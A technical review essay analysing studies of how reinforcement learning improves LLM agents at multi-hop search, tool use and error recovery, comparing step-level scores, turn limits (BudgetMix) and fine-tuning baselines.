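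### Many dependent questions need only one search

With one search, the starting model solved 67 of the 100 questions that were supposed to need two. Many of these questions may not have needed the second search. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined 100 HotpotQA questions of this type and judged that only 27 required two steps.

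Another 35 were easy because the distractor paragraphs were weak. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. Only one of its ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without learning anything about the reserve. A further 26 questions contained more clues than a reader needed, and 8 did not require two steps. Zhai and colleagues used the same ten-paragraph format, so their agent could often take the same shortcuts.

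This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning taught the agent to combine searches. If the proportion is similar in their sample, only about a quarter of the questions tested that ability. *MuSiQue* (2021) would be a stricter test, because it builds each question from simpler ones and selects combinations in which the steps depend on each other. A larger collection of documents would also make it harder to find the final page without the name from the first.

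### Reinforcement learning against scripted demonstrations

The evidence that reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning is stronger. On questions that required dependent searches, the RL model solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the RL model missed (sign test, p ≈ 0.02). The size of the lead is uncertain, since it was eight questions when the models were limited to five searches but three questions when they were limited to three searches.

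Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both models trained on the same questions. But the amount of training also differed. Fine-tuning went through the 200 demonstrations three times in about 12 minutes. Reinforcement learning took about 55 hours, and the model made 16,000 attempts of its own in that time.

The demonstrations were also narrow. A program generated them from HotpotQA's labels for the paragraphs that held the evidence, so every search used the exact title of a useful paragraph and none failed. A model trained on them got no practice at recovering from a bad search. After fine-tuning, its 64 attempts at a question contained only 14.7 different sequences of searches on average, which gave it fewer ways to find the answer by chance. A varied set of real runs might have worked better.

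The study also does not firmly establish that fine-tuning shrank the range of questions the model could solve. The fine-tuned model solved three dependent questions that the starting model could not, and failed seven that the starting model could solve, but this difference is not statistically significant (sign test, p ≈ 0.34).

A fairer comparison is with a model fine-tuned on its own successful attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues made this comparison on their rewriting problems. The fine-tuned model improved faster at first but levelled off, while the RL model kept improving. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it can discourage steps that are more common in the failures.

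*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage for reinforcement learning. The model already knew two functions that transform text, and reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the result of the other, in combinations it had never seen. Next-token training on the same data didn't teach it to do this. Combining functions this way resembles a dependent search, where the result of one step becomes the input to the next. Both experiments make it more plausible that the learning signal matters, though they used artificial tasks without a search engine.

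### Better searches or better use of the results

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the RL model improved mainly in how it used the text it retrieved, and less in what it searched for. Their main evidence is the starting model's perplexity on 200 of the RL model's successful runs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing from, so higher perplexity means the starting model was less likely to produce that text. It was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning and answers, which suggests that the reasoning changed more.

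But reasoning may be harder to predict than a search query, which often repeats names from the question. The fine-tuned model's runs suggest this. Their perplexity was 2.73 for queries and 3.93 for reasoning, almost the same ratio, even though that model did worse on these questions. Measuring the starting model's perplexity on its own runs would show how much of the difference existed before training.

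The team also combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning. It took the queries and results from each model's first successful attempt and had both models write an answer from each set.

| Searches from | Answer from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 10 of 77 |
| Starting model | RL model | 11 of 77 |
| RL model | Starting model | 12 of 81 |
| RL model | RL model | 12 of 81 |

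Changing the model that wrote the answer changed the score by at most one question. The team interprets this test as slightly favouring better searches, contrary to the paper's overall conclusion, but the differences are too small to support either view. The low scores are also odd, because each set of searches had already led to a correct answer once. The team attributes them to the simplified prompt it used for this test.

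The five newly solved questions suggest that better searching may be hard to separate from better use of the retrieved text. The starting model usually found the right first paragraph, but then repeated its first question in other words, wrote too narrow a query, or picked the wrong name from the text. The RL model tended to copy the right name directly, and this better use of the text led to a better second search. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which studies agents that search with images and text, reports that reinforcement learning improved both the queries and the use of the results.

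In single attempts at the independent questions, the starting model's success rate fell from 31.6% to 18.6% when the limit rose from two searches to five, while the RL model's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. Extra searches shouldn't hurt an agent that stops once it has the evidence. The starting model may have kept searching until it lost track of the question, whereas a limit of two forced it to answer. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the agent to stop and answer without being forced to, which made it more reliable on questions it could already solve.

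## Which steps improve after multi-turn reinforcement learning

Zhai and colleagues counted solved questions, but that count can't show which of an agent's actions reinforcement learning has improved. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured this more directly by putting a model from before training and one from after it at the same point in the same run, then scoring what each did next. The trained models completed more tasks, but their ordinary steps were no better than before. They did better mainly after something had gone wrong.

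### Scoring a single step

The main experiments used four environments:

- **FrozenLake:** the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole, with up to 70 moves.
- **DeepCoder-MT:** the agent submits a program, sees the results of unit tests and revises it, with up to 10 submissions.
- **BFCL:** the agent completes requests by calling tools, with up to 24 turns.
- **InterCode-SQL:** the agent writes database queries and sees their results, with up to 10 turns.

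Only the first two allow a reliable score for each step. In FrozenLake, a program can work backwards from the goal to find the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. With b turns left, the value of action a in position s is

Q_b(s, a) = r(s, a) + 0.95 × max Q_{b−1}(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next position and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the goal is five moves away. A move along the shortest path is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A move in the opposite direction adds two moves to the path, so it is worth 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. A move into a hole is worth nothing.

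In DeepCoder-MT, the score of a step is the share of the official unit tests that the submitted program passes.

The models that Zhu and colleagues call "base" had almost certainly been post-trained. The appendix names them as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen lists the training stage of Qwen3-4B as "Pretraining & Post-training" and releases the pretrained-only version separately as Qwen3-4B-Base. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned in post-training from larger Qwen3 models, whose own post-training had included reinforcement learning on multi-turn tool use. The experiments therefore measure what further reinforcement learning adds to a model that already follows instructions and may have picked up some agent skills from the larger models.

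### Ordinary steps and steps after an error

The trained models solved more tasks than the starting models, and they stayed ahead as the number of attempts at each task rose to 128. In the maths experiments of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the starting models overtook the trained ones as attempts increased.

The trained model was Qwen3-4B after GRPO with a reward only for finishing the task. To compare its steps with the starting model's, the team took points from the middle of runs, half from each model. Each model proposed 16 next actions at every point, and the team averaged the actions' scores.

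The team created error states in FrozenLake by inserting a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it had a smaller model alter the program so that fewer tests passed. The two models being compared then continued from the same error state.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
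| Error states where the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model may have tied with the starting model in some of the ordinary states where it didn't do better, but its average score across ordinary states was also no higher, and if anything slightly lower. Some ordinary states must have followed natural errors, so the trained model may have done even worse on the rest. If a fifth of the DeepCoder-MT states followed an error, and the trained model did better in 67.3% of those, it did better in only about 42% of the others.

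The success rates are weaker evidence of recovery than the step scores. A model that finishes more tasks overall should also finish more after an error, and the team didn't report success rates from undamaged states for comparison. The step scores include such a comparison, and the result reverses there.

Inserted errors may also differ from the mistakes that agents make themselves, and Zhu and colleagues describe them as proxies. For a test on BFCL, they collected 191 partial runs in which one of the models' own tool calls had failed, about half from each model, and gave both models one action to correct the error. The trained model succeeded in 41.4% of cases and the starting model in 27.2%. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't support, while the starting model repeated the mistake. Reinforcement learning seems to weaken the tendency to copy a failed call,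 although the trained model still failed to correct most errors.

The trained model's lower scores on ordinary steps don't necessarily mean that it had become less skilled, because the step scores penalise some behaviour that doesn't reduce the training reward. In FrozenLake, a two-move detour lowers a move's value by about 10%, but the training reward is the same as long as the agent reaches the goal in time. In DeepCoder-MT, a rough first program gets a low score even if the model submits it to find out what the tests require. The model may have learned in training to take such detours and submit such drafts because it could correct them later.

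### The advantage depends on having enough turns

Early in a run, the trained model's steps were no better than the starting model's, and sometimes worse, but later they were better. This may largely reflect improved recovery from mistakes, since an agent has had more chances to make mistakes by then, and the tasks it finishes without trouble have already ended and contribute no more states.

If the benefit of multi-turn reinforcement learning comes from correcting errors, it should shrink when the model has few turns to correct them. Suppose the starting model solves a programming problem on its first submission 30% of the time and repairs a wrong program 5% of the time on each later turn, while the trained model's rates are 27% and 12%. The starting model would be ahead by 30% to 27% after one turn, but the trained model would be ahead by 77% to 56% after ten.

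Zhu and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the number of turns. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts. BudgetMix is the team's method of varying the turn limit during training.

| Environment and model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, starting model | 30.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| FrozenLake, standard RL | 28.7% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 72.4% |
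| FrozenLake, BudgetMix RL | 37.6% | 61.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, starting model | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, standard RL | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT, BudgetMix RL | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, starting model | 3.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| BFCL, standard RL | 2.5% | 17.6% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| BFCL, BudgetMix RL | 8.5% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
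| InterCode-SQL, starting model | 23.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| InterCode-SQL, standard RL | 23.1% | 32.2% | 37.4% | 46.0% |
| InterCode-SQL, BudgetMix RL | 28.9% | 37.7% | 42.9% | 47.5% |

With a quarter of the turns, standard reinforcement learning gave no advantage in any of the four environments, and in DeepCoder-MT the trained model was nearly 5 points behind. Some tasks can't be solved in so few turns, such as a FrozenLake map whose shortest path is too long. But a single correct submission can solve any DeepCoder-MT problem, so impossible tasks can't explain the result there.

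The prompt included the models' turn limit, so the trained model could in principle have changed its approach. But standard training had always used the full limit, so the model had no practice with a short one.

### Varying the turn limit during training

The trade-off developed gradually. While training a model on DeepCoder-MT, the team repeatedly tested it on a fixed set of 512 states. The reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training, but the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. Step scores also tended to fall in FrozenLake as whole-run rewards rose. All the test states came from the starting model's runs, so they may have become less typical of the situations the trained model encountered. The main comparison avoids this problem by drawing equally on both models' runs.

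BudgetMix RL keeps the same reward but chooses the turn limit at random for each group of attempts:

T = ⌈(k/10) × T_max⌉, with k drawn uniformly from 1 to 10.

For a task with a maximum of ten turns, the limit is drawn at random from one to ten, with each value equally likely. An agent that runs out of turns gets no reward, so a detour or a careless first draft can now lose it the reward. The model still practices long runs when the limit is high.

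Averaged over both model sizes, the four environments and three training algorithms, the method beat standard training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. With all the turns, it was still slightly ahead on average. Scores for single steps stayed level or rose slightly during training. A reward for the final result alone can therefore produce better steps if the training conditions make early mistakes more damaging.

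More detailed feedback can also improve single steps. The team tested GiGPO, an algorithm that compares the actions an agent took from the same state across several attempts. In FrozenLake, where attempts often pass through the same position, a model trained with GiGPO chose better actions than the starting model in both ordinary and error states. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 38.4% of the tasks. GiGPO had no such benefit in DeepCoder-MT, where attempts rarely reach exactly the same state. The failure to improve ordinary steps thus depends on the training signal and conditions, and other forms of reinforcement learning may avoid it.

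### Plausible steps in an improbable run

To explain how a model could complete more tasks without choosing better steps, Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities the two models assigned to actions and to whole runs. They used Terminal-Bench, a more realistic test they had added to the main four.

The negative log-probability of an action under the starting model, summed over the action's tokens, averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own. The two distributions overlapped substantially, so the starting model could plausibly have taken most of the trained model's actions.

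For a whole run, they calculated

Σ [log p_RL(rᵢ | hᵢ) − log p_start(rᵢ | hᵢ)],

where rᵢ is everything the agent wrote at turn i, including its reasoning, and hᵢ is the record up to that point. A positive total means that the run is more probable under the trained model. The total averaged about 228 for the trained model's successful runs and 26 for the starting model's.

Modest differences in the probability of each action compound over a run. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and at each one the trained model takes a certain action with probability 60% and the starting model with probability 30%. The probability of the whole run is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, under the trained model, and 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion, under the starting model. The trained model is about a million times as likely to produce the run, even though none of the actions is unusual for the starting model.

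The starting model's chance of success can be much higher than 1 in 29 billion, because many other runs may also succeed. If there are three good actions at each of 20 steps, and the starting model takes each with probability 30%, it takes a good action 90% of the time. There are then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, successful runs. Each has a probability of 1 in 29 billion, but together they give the model a 12% chance of success. Pass@k depends on this total probability, so the improbability of the trained model's runs can't by itself explain why the starting model solves fewer tasks.

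The figure of 228 includes the reasoning, so it may also reflect changes that have little to do with the agent's actions. Two models could take identical actions and still differ greatly if they described them in different words. Run length does not explain the difference between 228 and 26, because a gap of 186 remained when the team compared runs of similar length.

The 26 for the starting model's own runs is also suspiciously high. Text sampled from a model should, on average, be at least as probable under that model as under any other. Selecting only successful runs can reverse this, but by an average of at most log(1/s), where s is the success rate. If one run in 20 succeeds, that limit is about 3. The sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, may explain the excess. If the team calculated probabilities without adjusting for it, a model that had only become more confident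 in the same choices would give these runs a higher probability. Greater confidence could also account for some of the 228.

The likelihoods show that training changed how the model wrote whole runs but left most individual actions plausible. Comparing steps at the same states gives much better evidence of what that change achieved.

### Persistence, recovery and better actions

Recovering from errors matters for finishing tasks, although its effect is hard to isolate. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Part of this gap could be because errors in easier tasks may be easier to fix. Agents that recovered from only some of their errors in a run succeeded about as often as those that recovered from none, as expected if a single remaining error is often enough to make a run fail.

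Methods other than reinforcement learning can also teach persistence. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a post-trained model, on office work such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.5, then used reinforcement learning. They tested it on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

| Measure | Starting model | After demonstrations | After RL |
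|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with tool calls per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool errors per task | 2.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Numerical errors fixed | 60.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Wrote the file despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Completed the task | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| GDPval score | 32.4% | 45.3% | 51.0% |

The demonstrations produced nearly all the added persistence and most of the improvement in fixing errors. Reinforcement learning shortened the runs slightly and made the agent more likely to produce a finished file. Tool errors per step fell only slightly, from 0.43 in the starting model to 0.42 after demonstrations and 0.39 after reinforcement learning. The agent improved a great deal while making tool errors almost as often, which fits the findings of Zhu and colleagues.

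Error recovery can remain a weakness after training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 runs by an agent trained on demonstrations, before and after reinforcement learning. The agent got better at solving tasks after a failed command and at checking what it had written, but error recovery was still the weakest of the abilities measured. The paper suggests that error recovery may need its own training data or methods.

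*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) found a clear improvement in ordinary steps. It compared two 7-billion-parameter models from the same project, one fine-tuned on demonstrations and one trained with RL, on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Each model started from 115 states exactly two actions from success and had two actions to finish. The RL-trained model succeeded in 95.7% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 56.5%. Neither had room to correct a mistake, so recovery can't explain the difference. In one case, the agent was holding a pencil that it had to put on a shelf. The fine-tuned model used its first action to look around, while the RL-trained model walked to a shelf and put the pencil on it.

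The RL-trained model's advantage also appeared early. In a second set of tasks, it came within two actions of success in 47.5% of runs after eight actions, while the fine-tuned model did so in 15.8% of runs after 48 actions.

The fine-tuned model often got stuck in loops, which gave reinforcement learning an obvious fault to correct. In the main set of tasks, 104 of its 120 runs never came within two actions of success, and 102 of those got stuck in loops. It repeated its previous action on 66.7% of the steps in these 104 runs. The RL-trained model had only 21 runs that never came within two actions of success, and it repeated its previous action on 43.4% of the steps in them. Breaking out of a loop counts as persistence over a whole run, but it also means choosing a better next action, so the distinction between recovery and single-step skill is less sharp than it appears. What reinforcement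 learning improves probably depends on what the starting model does badly.

Zhu and colleagues started with models that could already write valid actions and choose sensible ones, so those models had less room to improve on ordinary steps. The results may therefore not carry over to pretrained-only models. A pretrained-only model that breaks the format or repeats itself might improve at almost every step.

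The environments also limit the findings. A wrong move in FrozenLake usually wastes two turns, and a bad program in DeepCoder-MT wastes one submission. An agent working on a large software project may not learn for many steps that it has misunderstood the problem, and no program can calculate the exact value of each action. Some mistakes can't be undone, so an agent that transfers money or deletes database records must get those steps right the first time, however well it recovers from other errors.
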